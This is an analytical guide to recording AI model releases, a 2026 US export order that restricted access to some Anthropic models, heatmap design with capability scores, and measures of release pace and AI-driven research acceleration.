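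Access can also stay narrow after a legal restriction ends. From 30 June, nobody needed an export licence for Mythos 5, but Anthropic wrote in a post that day that it was still talking with the government about restoring access for its other partners, at home and abroad. A single "restricted until" field would show the wrong date for those partners.

The "authority cited" field also has to be separate. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies and a regulation on military-intelligence users. The regulation is tied to specific countries, including China and Russia, but the licence requirement applied to foreigners from every country. Someone who inferred the scope from the regulation would leave out users in Canada and France.

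It is also doubtful that Commerce had the power to do this. Mayer Brown notes that three BIS opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. A bill in Congress would give BIS that power, which suggests that some lawmakers thought BIS lacked it. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that Fable 5's users see only its answers, not its weights or code, so it is a stretch to say that Anthropic has released the technology to them.

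The essay also considers a likely reply from Commerce, that answering questions might amount to handing over the model because foreign laboratories can train their own models on its answers (distillation). But people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, and the export rules still don't count giving that version to a foreigner in the US as an export. The comparison is a good argument against Commerce's reading, though a court might not accept it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. If a court rules against Commerce, the compiler should update the authority field but not the access rows, because users lost the models whether or not the order was lawful.

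AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft export list of 16 October 2026 includes 23 AI technologies and covers the deployment of restricted models overseas. The draft doesn't cover foreigners who use those models through websites, apps or APIs, and it exempts technology that is already public. An entry that read "China restricts AI exports" could make readers think that foreign programmers had lost access to DeepSeek's API, but they would keep it even if this list were finalized.

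ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The registration duty therefore needs its own row as a binding rule, separate from the row for the proposed list, where "in effect" would normally be blank because the list is still a draft.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 affects users less directly because it controls computing power. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Commey points out that chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. The entry should list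 "chips" as the thing controlled and have no linked access rows, because nobody lost access to a model when the rule took effect.

### Testing whether an event caused a change

To judge whether a law, government order or company restriction caused a change in access, a compiler can check the timing, the reasons each party gave, what happened to models the measure didn't cover, and whether anything else could explain the change. It helps to check each causal link separately, because the evidence for two links in the same case can be very different.

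The evidence that the June order caused Anthropic's shutdown is about as strong as public evidence gets. Anthropic suspended the models on the day the order arrived and gave the order as its reason. Its other models, which the order didn't cover, stayed available. Anthropic also argued publicly that the finding was minor, which counts against the main rival explanation, that it would have withdrawn Fable 5 anyway to fix its safeguards. GovAI, by contrast, had to judge from public sources whether data protection law had caused most of the European delays it studied.

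The order caused the shutdown, but the notes should say that Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from foreign users. A company that already checked its customers' nationality might have kept serving Americans.

The government's reasons for issuing the order are much less clear. Its relations with Anthropic had broken down earlier in the year over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist. That dispute may explain some of the order's severity. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. If so, a new report about the safeguards explains why officials acted on 12 June and not before the launch, which the earlier dispute does not.

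If Anthropic is right that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, the report alone can't explain why only Anthropic's models needed a licence. However, the government said it was concerned about the overall risk of those models reaching foreign military intelligence, and GPT-5.5 may not have posed the same risk.

GPT-5.6 can't serve as an unaffected comparison. OpenAI released it in the same month and the order didn't cover it, but the government asked OpenAI to limit it too. It is more useful for testing whether officials singled out Anthropic. The request to OpenAI suggests that their concern about powerful models extended beyond one company. Anthropic still got a binding order where OpenAI got a request, which may reflect hostility. Officials may also have had no need to order OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, because it wasn't yet on sale and OpenAI agreed to wait.

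The timing does little to explain why the government relented, because several possible causes fell within the same two weeks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic on 14 June. The customer sued on 23 June, and the members of Congress had asked for answers by 26 June, the day Commerce cleared Mythos 5 for some organisations. During those two weeks, Anthropic was also building its new safeguard and promising the government earlier access to future models.

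Lutnick's statement referred to the risks "now presented" by the models, which suggests that the changes at Anthropic mattered. But Fox Business noted that it wasn't clear which changes or assurances had led officials to withdraw the controls. A chronology can therefore record only that Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to a new evaluation of the risks.

OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June and released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days later. In its announcement, OpenAI said it was phasing the release because the government had asked it to and because it was uncertain how people might use the model's stronger abilities. It might therefore have held a short preview without being asked. Assuming OpenAI would otherwise have begun the release on 26 June, the government's request delayed public access by between zero and 13 days, and the record should give that range.

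The effect of the November chip rule will take longer to test. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips. The compiler should record this forecast now, with its date and conditions. If Moonshot's next gap is longer, the compiler should first check how much overseas computing power the company lost, and then whether Chinese developers that never depended on overseas data centres also slowed down. A slowdown across all of them would suggest another cause.

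## Turning the record into a heatmap

A chronology of releases, access and control events can run to thousands of rows, too many to read in order. A heatmap reduces them to a grid with one number per cell, shown as a colour, so a reader can quickly compare twenty developers over four years. This discards most of the record, and two analysts can make heatmaps from the same events that support opposite conclusions.

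### Choosing rows and columns

The heatmap's rows can be developers, for comparing companies, or user groups, for studying who has access. The label on a developer row should include whose access it covers, such as "Anthropic, general public". On 30 June 2026, the best Anthropic model open to the public was Claude Opus 4.8, but Anthropic had by then restored the stronger Mythos 5 to some US organisations, so a row labelled only "Anthropic" can't be right for both groups.

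The columns are usually months, which is about right for tracking the best available model. Epoch AI counts 17models that took the top ECI score after GPT-4 and by June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. On a weekly grid, the top score would change in only about one column in seven. A record of access may need weekly columns, however, because a suspension can be much shorter than a month.

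A dating error of a few days can put a model in the wrong column. Epoch AI dates Claude 3 Opus to 29 February 2024, four days before Anthropic released it, so a monthly grid built on that date puts the model in February instead of March.

Time zones cause the same trouble. *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a page from the outage monitor IsDown, has 12 June in its heading but times the suspension notice at 12:50am on 13 June. IsDown's running log lists the notice under 12 June at "00:50 UTC", which, if read literally, is more than 20 hours before Anthropic received the government's order. The log apparently groups UTC times under dates from another time zone. An analyst should convert every time to one zone before assigning events to columns.

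### Three formulas for a cell

The simplest cell is a count of events:

N(r, t) = number of events for row r dated in month t

A heatmap shaded by the number of entries makes busy months look important. In the data Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, seven scored models came out in June and twelve in July. July's cell would be much darker, although only June produced a new top score (Fable 5). Also counting control events and access changes distorts the picture further. The dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alone adds six entries to Anthropic's June cell, though the public had Fable 5 for only about three days that month. A count is a fair measure of activity, but each kind of event needs its own grid.

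A score cell gives the highest capability available to a group:

S(r, t) = highest C_m among the models that row r's users could use on at least one day of month t

C_m is the model's ECI. This version is called the monthly maximum below. A stricter version, the month-end score, considers only the models available on the last day of the month.

The third kind of cell gives the share of days on which a model was available:

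A(m, t) = days in month t on which users had model m / days in month t

Even this calculation needs a counting rule. Fable 5 was available from some point on 9 June until the evening of 12 June, Washington time. Counting every day with any access gives four days out of 30, or 13%, while counting only complete days gives two, or 7%. The elapsed time was a little over three days, which the example below rounds to three, or 10%. Any of these rules will do if the analyst applies it to every model.

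### Fable 5 in June 2026

In Epoch AI's table of models up to June 2026, Fable 5 has a score of 161.00, Opus 4.8 has 158.27 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.29. Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May, and Anthropic kept it available when it suspended Fable 5. GPT-5.5 Pro came out on 23 April and stayed available throughout. For the general public, those facts produce these cells:

| Row | Cell | May | June | July |
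|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Monthly maximum | 158.27 | 161.00 | 161.00 |
| Anthropic | Month-end score | 158.27 | 158.27 | 161.00 |
| All developers | Monthly maximum | 161.29 | 161.29 | 161.29 |
| All developers | Month-end score | 161.29 | 161.29 | 161.29 |
| Fable 5 | Share of days | 0% | 10% | 100% |

The table has no scores for models released in July. In the September data, none of those models beats either Fable 5 or GPT-5.5 Pro, so leaving them out doesn't affect the July column.

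Anthropic's month-end score rose in July only because a model released three weeks earlier became available again. An analyst who saw only the month-end scores would conclude that the company made no progress in June and released something much better in July, while one who saw only the monthly maximum would conclude that it improved in June and kept the gain.

The all-developers rows show no sign of the withdrawal. That is fair for a customer who could easily switch to OpenAI, but not for a company that had built its software on Fable 5 or for anyone studying the effect of the government's order. The share of days does show a problem in June, but a launch late in the month could also produce 10% followed by 100%. A small "withdrawn" mark in the June cell would distinguish the two.

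Averaging the best available score over the days of the month is a reasonable compromise. Three days at 161.00 and 27 at 158.27 give Anthropic 158.54 for June, which reflects both the release and the suspension. But no model has that score, so a reader can't trace the cell to a particular model.

Anthropic's two June cells differ by 2.73 points, which is also small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. In the same table, Fable 5's interval runs from 158.16 to 169.22 and Opus 4.8's from 154.62 to 165.90. The September data are better evidence of a real difference, because the gap is 4.75 points and the intervals barely overlap. Fable 5's starts at 159.33 and Opus 4.8's ends at 159.77.

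The September data also change the all-developers rows. Fable 5 now leads GPT-5.5 Pro by 162.48 to 161.71, so the monthly maximum rises in June and the month-end score rises in July. These increases indicate a new frontier that the earlier table did not show.

This was the second reversal that summer. In mid-June, ProPakistani reported that Epoch AI ranked Fable 5 first with 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro second with 160. By 8 July, when Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the analysis that contains the earlier table, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead. An even older Epoch AI file gives GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 159.35. Refits alone have raised its score by 2.36 points since then, almost as much as the 2.73 points at stake in Anthropic's row.

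Rounding to whole points would have prevented the later reversal, because the two models tie at 161 in the earlier table and at 162 in September. But rounding also puts scores of 161.49 and 161.51 a full point apart. A safer check is to draw the grid from two downloads and treat any cell whose ranking changes between them as undecided.

### Gaps that disappear

A monthly maximum falls only if the best model is missing for the whole month. If a developer withdrew its best model on 2 July and restored it on 31 August, users would lose it for 60 days and neither month's cell would change. If the heatmap used month-end scores instead, an outage of a few hours on 31 July could lower the score for all of July.

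Weekly columns would clearly show the Fable 5 suspension. With weeks that start on Monday, Anthropic's maximum drops from 161.00 to 158.27 for the weeks of 15 and 22 June, then returns to 161.00. The nineteen-day absence appears as a two-week gap, slightly shorter than the actual suspension.

Narrow columns also make the grid more sensitive to bad reports. Tech Jacks Solutions' *[Withdrawn] Earlier Report That the Fable 5 API Had Been Restored* (2026) is what remains of a story that the site retracted on 22 June because Fable 5 was still suspended. Entering the false restoration would not have changed Anthropic's monthly maximum, which was already 161.00, but it could easily have wrongly filled one of the two missing weeks. This is a good reason to correct the event table and redraw the grid from it, and never to edit a cell by hand.

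### Choosing the colours

Readers have expectations about what colours mean before they look at a legend. In *Effects of data distribution and granularity on color semantics*, Zimnicki, Tseng and colleagues (2023) showed 1,723 people in the US coloured maps without legends and asked which side had the larger values. Overall, people tended to choose the darker side, and they did so consistently with single-hue blue and red scales, on both black and white backgrounds and for both coarse grids and smooth maps.

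Scales with several hues were less reliable. Two of the ten scales, viridis and plasma, run from dark blue or purple to yellow. On grids, people still chose the darker side more often than chance, except when the background was black and the data weren't shifted towards the dark end.

Much Python charting software defaults to viridis, a color scale that shows the highest values in yellow. On a white page, a reader who skips the legend may therefore mistake the dark cells of 2023 for the strongest models. A single hue that darkens as the score rises avoids this. However, the experiment tested only which end of the scale people took to mean "more", and a clear legend would probably prevent many of these mistakes.

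People also misjudge the values themselves. In *Measuring the Effects of Scalar and Spherical Colormaps* (2018), participants judged values from coloured tubes in images based on brain scans. With a rainbow scale of constant brightness, more than half the answers were too high in each of the 12 bins the researchers checked. The grey scale had the lowest average accuracy. A flat grid looks very different from tubes in a brain scan, so the errors may differ in size, but printing the score in each cell removes the need to judge it by colour.

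A colour scale that works well on one dataset can fail on another. The usual tests measure how quickly the visible colour changes as the value rises, and they weight every part of the scale equally. *Beyond the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Duan et al., 2026) instead measures the colour differences that appear when a scale is applied to real data. Its ranking of colour scales changed substantially when most values fell in a narrow range.

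ECI scores can easily have this problem. In the September data, they run from 54.33 for an early StableLM model to 162.48 for Fable 5. If the colours cover that whole range, the 4.75 points between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 take up 4% of it. If the range is divided into nine equal bands, every record-setting model from Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to Fable 5 gets the same colour. If the colours run from 140 to 165 instead, the 4.75-point gap takes up 19% of the range.

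An outlier at the top has a similar effect. The dashboard Globaia gives Claude Fable 5.2 an ECI of 174 in November 2026. Raising the top of the scale from 165 to 174 to fit this score would shrink the gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 to 14% of the range and make every older cell paler. Someone comparing the October and December editions might think the older models had got worse. Charting software often fits the colour range to the data automatically, so the analyst has to set fixed limits and either mark scores beyond them or redraw the earlier editions too.

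Histogram equalisation, which gives crowded ranges of data more of the colour scale, is usually a mistake for ECI. It would separate the leading models more clearly, but many of the differences it would bring out are smaller than the uncertainty. Epoch AI also designed the index to be linear, so that a 10-point rise should mean the same anywhere on it. Evenly spaced colours preserve that property, which equalisation would undo.

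Colour bands create false contrasts at their edges. With bands five points wide, Claude Opus 4.6 (154.98) and GPT-5.2 Pro (155.07) get different colours, while GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.5 (158.67) share one. A continuous scale with printed scores is usually better.

The legend should name the index, its version and the download date. Globaia used Artificial Analysis' index until November 2026, then switched to the ECI because the latest version of the old index had re-scored only the newest models. Colours from before and after the switch aren't comparable.

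### Blank cells and recent months

On a scale that runs from white to dark blue, an empty white cell looks like the lowest possible score. It may mean several different things, and each needs its own mark:

| Meaning of the empty cell | How to mark it |
|---|---|
| Someone checked and found no events | Print "0" |
| The group had no model it could use | Print "none" |
| The group had a model, but nobody has scored it | Grey, with the model's name |
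| Nobody has checked | Diagonal lines |
| The developer didn't exist yet | Leave out the cell's border |

Nvidia's cell for June 2026 shows why the distinction is useful. Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra on 4 June, but the model has no score in Epoch AI's earlier table. Its score in the September table is 143.11. If a chart built from the earlier table treated blanks as zeros, it would show Nvidia with no capability in the month it released the model.

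The newest columns are also incomplete because of reporting lags in Epoch AI's database. The September data contain twelve scored models for July but only five for August, none released after 13 August. Developers may have released fewer models, or later August models may not yet have had enough benchmark results to be scored. The grid doesn't show which explanation is right, so the analyst should shade recent columns as provisional. If the record includes the date each entry was added, the analyst can apply the same cut-off to every month, such as counting only models added within 60 days of release.

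### When one score hides a jump

A general score can stay almost level while one ability improves sharply. In the September data, the score of Anthropic's best public model rose from 154.98 in March 2026 to 155.93 in April, when Opus 4.7 replaced Opus 4.6, so the heatmap cells for those two months would look nearly identical. But in April, Anthropic also gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) places that model about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months.

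Changing the row to "selected organisations" wouldn't help, because Mythos Preview has no general score in the September data. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI added 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to build a separate Cyber ECI, which can cover models that lack a general score.

Evidence beyond Epoch AI's index also supports the finding. The UK's AI Security Institute measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a human. In February it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months at 80% reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have since exceeded the institute's projections.

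A separate grid for each field, with the same rows and months, would show the jump. The grids can share one colour scale because Epoch AI aligns its field scores with the general index. But more cells will be blank, because a model normally needs scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in a field to get a field score.

A lead in general scores can also disappear in a field grid. The Decoder reported that Epoch AI's general score was 159 for Claude Opus 5 and 161 for Fable 5, but both scored 161 on the software engineering index. A programmer choosing between them would learn more from the software grid than from the general one.

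Even a field score combines different skills. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at exploiting known software flaws, which is mostly what the cyber benchmarks test, but found much less evidence of a leap in discovering new ones. An analyst who labelled the cell "cyber capability" would claim more than the benchmarks measured.

### When to use another chart

| Chart | Best use | What it shows for Fable 5 in June 2026 |
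|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Finding patterns across many developers and months | One cell, whose value depends on the rule |
| Step chart | Showing when a score changed and by how much, for a few developers | Anthropic's line rises on 9 June and falls on 12 June |
| Interval bars | Comparing how long each group had access | A bar about three days long, then a gap until 1 July |
| Plain table | Giving causes, disputes and sources for a few events | Each event on its own dated row |

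Step charts need a clear rule for withdrawals. The line on Epoch AI's frontier chart rises whenever a model beats every earlier one, so it can never fall. The analyst has to plot the best model available on each day to show the drop on 12 June. Epoch AI also warns that its chart uses current scores and counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader.

Interval bars are the best choice for access because they show a gap at its true length wherever it falls in the month. They can also show uncertain dates. For example, Mythos 5 returned to approved US organisations between 26 and 30 June, so its bar can fade in over those days. Bars need labels to show capability, and they become hard to follow with more than about thirty models.

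For a single case like the Fable 5 suspension, a table is better than any of the charts, because readers need to know who ordered what and how good the evidence is. A heatmap is more useful for finding such cases. If each cell links to its rows in the event table, a reader who notices an odd colour can check what caused it.

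## Measuring the pace of releases

The unit of release cadence is the gap, the number of days from one release to the next. A developer with n release days has n − 1 gaps, so

mean gap = (last release day − first release day) / (n − 1)

The formula uses only the first and last dates, so the mean is the same whether the releases in between were evenly spaced or all came in one week. The median, which is the middle gap when the gaps are sorted by length, gives a better idea of a typical wait.

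In Epoch AI's September data, OpenAI released scored models on seven days from 11 December 2025 to 9 July 2026. The gaps between them were 56, 28, 12, 37, 12 and 65 days, with a mean of 35 and a median of 32.5. Leaving out GPT-5.5 Instant, which scores 15 points below GPT-5.5, merges two gaps into one of 77 days and raises the mean to 42 and the median to 37. With so few gaps, a single decision about which releases to count can look like a change of pace.

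The gap between two releases can be measured only after the second one. If a developer stops releasing models, its average gap therefore stays the same indefinitely, so a table of averages should also give the days since each developer's latest release.

### Combining developers

For a group, the analyst has to add rates of release, because gaps don't add. If developer i releases a model every g_i days on average, then

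1 / group gap = 1/g_1 + 1/g_2 + … + 1/g_k

If eight labs each release a model every 60 days, a new model appears every 7.5 days on average. With four labs, one appears every 15 days. A chart that starts with four labs and ends with eight would show the average gap between releases halving, even though no lab had sped up.

Across seven labs, Segreto found that the average gap between releases was 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in 2026 up to mid-July. Segreto calls the industry-wide figure largely a composition effect, meaning it comes from adding up many labs. But individual labs sped up too. Anthropic's average gap fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35 over the same years.

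The formula above can separate the two effects. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI together released a model about every 55 days, and the other five labs together released one about every 62 days. By 2026, each group was releasing one about every 16 days. So Anthropic and OpenAI account for about half of the increase, and the other half could come from new labs or from labs releasing models more often.

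The gap between releases in 2026 is 8 days, though the two busiest labs each release about once a month, because it counts releases from all the labs together. Pooling the labs doesn't explain most of the fall from 29 days to 8, because the group's release rate rose 3.6-fold over that period while Anthropic's rose fourfold and OpenAI's almost threefold.

### Where the tallies disagree

A wider count shows much less acceleration in 2026. These are the average gaps in days:

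| Tally | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, part year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segreto, flagships from 7 labs | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| Keenable, all public language models from 10 labs | 17.4 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 |

The last figure comes from the 55 releases that Keenable lists for the first 212 days of 2026. The release rate rose by about 13% from 2025 to 2026 on Keenable's list and by 75% on Segreto's. Tunguz (2026), in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, found no acceleration between November 2025 and August 2026, with major labs releasing about 20 models a month throughout.

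If flagship releases are increasing faster than releases in general, developers may be giving flagship names to updates they would once have treated as minor. Segreto similarly says that labs used to save their improvements for an annual flagship and now release them in smaller pieces. Late reporting in the tracker behind Keenable's list could also explain some of the difference.

The table compares five US developers using Epoch AI's September data. For each developer, a release day is any day on which it released at least one scored model. The table gives the median gap between release days, in days, with the mean in brackets. Each gap is counted in the year in which it ended.

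| Developer | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 103 (84) | 65 (66) | 24 (35) |
| OpenAI | 52 (51) | 41 (36) | 33 (35) |
| Google | 74 (61) | 19 (31) | 39 (40) |
| xAI | No gap yet | 74 (70) | 71 (82) |
| Meta | 85 (127) | 61 (61) | 92 (162) |

Anthropic's acceleration is clear on both this count and Segreto's. OpenAI's is weaker, because the mean gap between its releases hardly changed from 2025 to 2026 and has fallen much less since 2024 than Segreto found. Google sped up sharply in 2025 and then slowed. The Meta figures come from very few releases, and two of them, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, have dates one day apart.

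Segreto and SwiftAlerts both list no frontier model from Meta after Llama 4 in April 2025, but Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. In the Epoch AI data, Muse Spark scored 152.56, about 6 points behind the leading model at the time. Llama 4 Maverick was almost 12 points behind when it came out, so a rule that counts Llama 4 should also count Muse Spark.

### Setting releases beside capability

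More frequent releases matter less if each one is a smaller improvement. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Its two trend lines are also about 4.7 points apart at that release, which is roughly nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

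The exact date of the acceleration is uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated a 90% acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later scores. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall. The fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML, showed none. The three that accelerated lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

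More frequent releases can look like faster progress. Suppose a lab's best internal model improves by a steady 14 points a year. If the lab releases a model every six months, its public model is on average three months old, or 3.5 points behind. If it switches to monthly releases, the average delay falls to about half a month, or 0.6 points. The public would see an extra rise of about 3 points during the switch, even though research had not sped up. To guard against this effect, Epoch AI repeated its analysis with scores that rose smoothly between record-setting models, and it reached the same conclusion.

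Since September 2024, the top score has risen at a roughly steady 14 points a year, while Segreto's average gap between flagship releases has kept shrinking. At that rate, the top score rose about 0.54 points per flagship release in 2025 and 0.31 in 2026. Part of that drop comes from releases by labs behind the leader, which add to the count without raising the top score.

It is fairer to compare each lab with its own earlier models. Anthropic's best public score rose by an average of 3.1 points per improvement both in the year to November 2025 and in the months up to Fable 5, while the average time between improvements fell from 80 days to 49. Its models were therefore improving faster, and it wasn't just cutting the same progress into smaller pieces. The size of the speed-up depends on the end date, as these annual rates of gain in ECI points show:

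| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 to late 2025 | 14.4 | 12.6 |
| Late 2025 to the lab's latest record | 23.2 | 18.2 |
| Late 2025 to 13 August 2026 | 17.4 | 9.9 |

Ending the calculation on the day of a record exaggerates the pace, because it leaves out the wait for the next record. OpenAI appears to have sped up if the calculation ends with GPT-5.5 Pro in April, but to have slowed down if it ends in August. The rates are also imprecise because the scores are uncertain, by about 3 points either way for the newest models.

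### How long a model leads

GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI finds that no model since has led for as long. As of July 2026, the second-longest lead was o1's, at 98 days. Fable 5 may since have passed that, because no model in the September data scores higher. But Globaia's score for Fable 5.2 means Fable 5's lead ended by November, after less than six months, and the public couldn't use Fable 5 for 19 days of that time.

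Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead by a tiny margin, scoring 126.51 to GPT-4's 126.19 in the September data, with widely overlapping intervals. If Opus had scored half a point lower, GPT-4 would have kept its lead for about five more weeks, until GPT-4 Turbo arrived in April 2024. In either case, GPT-4 led for around a year.

A model's time in first place can be brief because the frontier is moving quickly, or because several labs are so close that a small improvement is enough to take the lead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) supports the second explanation. In March 2026, four companies were within 25 points of each other on the voting site Arena. Anthropic scored 1,503 and OpenAI scored 1,481, a gap that implies voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time.

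The burst of releases in July 2026 narrowed the gap between the labs further. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on 17 July that four of the ten highest-scoring models on its index had come out since 8 July. The number of labs with a model scoring at least 51 had risen from two to six in six weeks. Fable 5 was still first, but its lead had shrunk from four points to one. Customers had more good models to choose from as a result.

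### Two releases that count the same

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra would each add one to a chronology's count of flagships, even though they performed very differently on a hacking test. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

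The result doesn't show that a member of the public could use these models to break into a real company, because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also notes that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

A test of this kind can also turn a moderate improvement into a jump from never to always. If an attack has 20 steps and a model completes each one 80% of the time, it will finish the whole attack about 1% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish about 82% of the time. (This assumes that the steps are independent and the model gets one try at each.)

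The security company Irregular found a smaller but still large difference in its graded tests. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success on the easy challenges in one set rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra. Success on the hard challenges rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

By contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol's general score is only 2.4 points above GPT-5.5's and slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro's. A count of releases weights that modest step and the next one equally.

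### Do faster releases show AI improving itself?

Mollick (2026), a business school professor, argued in June that if AI could improve itself even in a very limited way, labs would release models and products faster. Mollick thought this was happening at Anthropic and OpenAI but at no other lab.

To test the claim, SwiftAlerts counted major releases over the four quarters to June 2026. Anthropic had six, OpenAI five, Google four, DeepSeek two and Meta none. Anthropic's rate had roughly tripled since early 2023 and OpenAI's had more than doubled. SwiftAlerts concluded that the pattern was real but warned that it didn't prove the cause.

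Even the pattern of only two labs speeding up is doubtful. Google was one release behind OpenAI, and SwiftAlerts kept it out of the accelerating group by treating its recent burst as catching up. Meta's count of zero leaves out Muse Spark. LM Market Cap's *Model Release Velocity*, which also counts small models, listed DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Nvidia as accelerating in October. DeepSeek's rate had risen from 0.7 to 1.7 models a month, proportionally much more than Anthropic's rise from 2.1 to 2.7. These figures compare each developer's last 90 days with its whole history, which favours developers that started slowly, but they are still hard to reconcile with the two-lab pattern.

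Even if only two labs had sped up, there would be possible reasons other than self-improvement. SwiftAlerts lists more funding, better management and a decision to release more often. The case for self-improvement is that Anthropic's engineers use its coding tool, Claude Code, to build the software that trains and tests the next Claude, and OpenAI's engineers do the same with Codex.

SwiftAlerts adds two developments that it thinks fit this account: new software uses Nvidia's chips more efficiently, and two prominent researchers had just joined OpenAI and Anthropic. But these work better as rival explanations, since more efficient computing and better staff would speed up a lab even if AI did none of its research.

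To tell the explanations apart, an analyst needs to know whether progress sped up by more than growth in computing power and staff would account for. Release dates don't show how much computing power or staff a company had. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got closer to an answer by spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Its main result, reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), was that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

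Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, and thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

This is much better evidence than a count of releases, but other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Outsiders also can't properly check the attribution to AI, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

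The study also helps explain why measures of activity are a poor guide to progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out why a large speed-up in work can produce a much smaller one in results. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study.)

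Capability depends on both training compute and better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress, perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

pace of new methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

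With experiment compute fixed, doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the estimate for tripling to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If this is roughly right, a lab could get several times as much work from its researchers and only double its rate of progress. These figures depend on the assumed formula and would be lower if labour mattered more than experiments.

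It is also unclear whether the speed-up will keep growing. Zinner (2026), in *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?*, notes that Anthropic's earlier reports had suggested a one-time jump from a single exceptional model, Mythos Preview. One very good tool could raise the rate of progress once, but if each generation of models speeds up work on the next, the rate should keep rising by more than extra compute and staff can explain. Distinguishing the two would take data on several generations of models, including when staff began using each one, which can be well before its release.

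### Forecasts of daily releases

Segreto projects that the seven labs together will release a flagship every day by about 2029. The calculation starts from the 8-day gap in 2026 and halves it each year, to 4, 2 and then 1. But the gap shrank by 24% from 2023 to 2024, by 52% the next year and by 43% the year after. The projected date moves to 2030 with the average rate over all three years, and to about 2034 with the first year's rate.

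The forecasts for single labs are later, around 2031 for Anthropic and 2033 for OpenAI. Google could reach that point in 2029 if it repeated its fastest year, but its average gap between releases grew in 2026, and it would never reach it if that trend continued.

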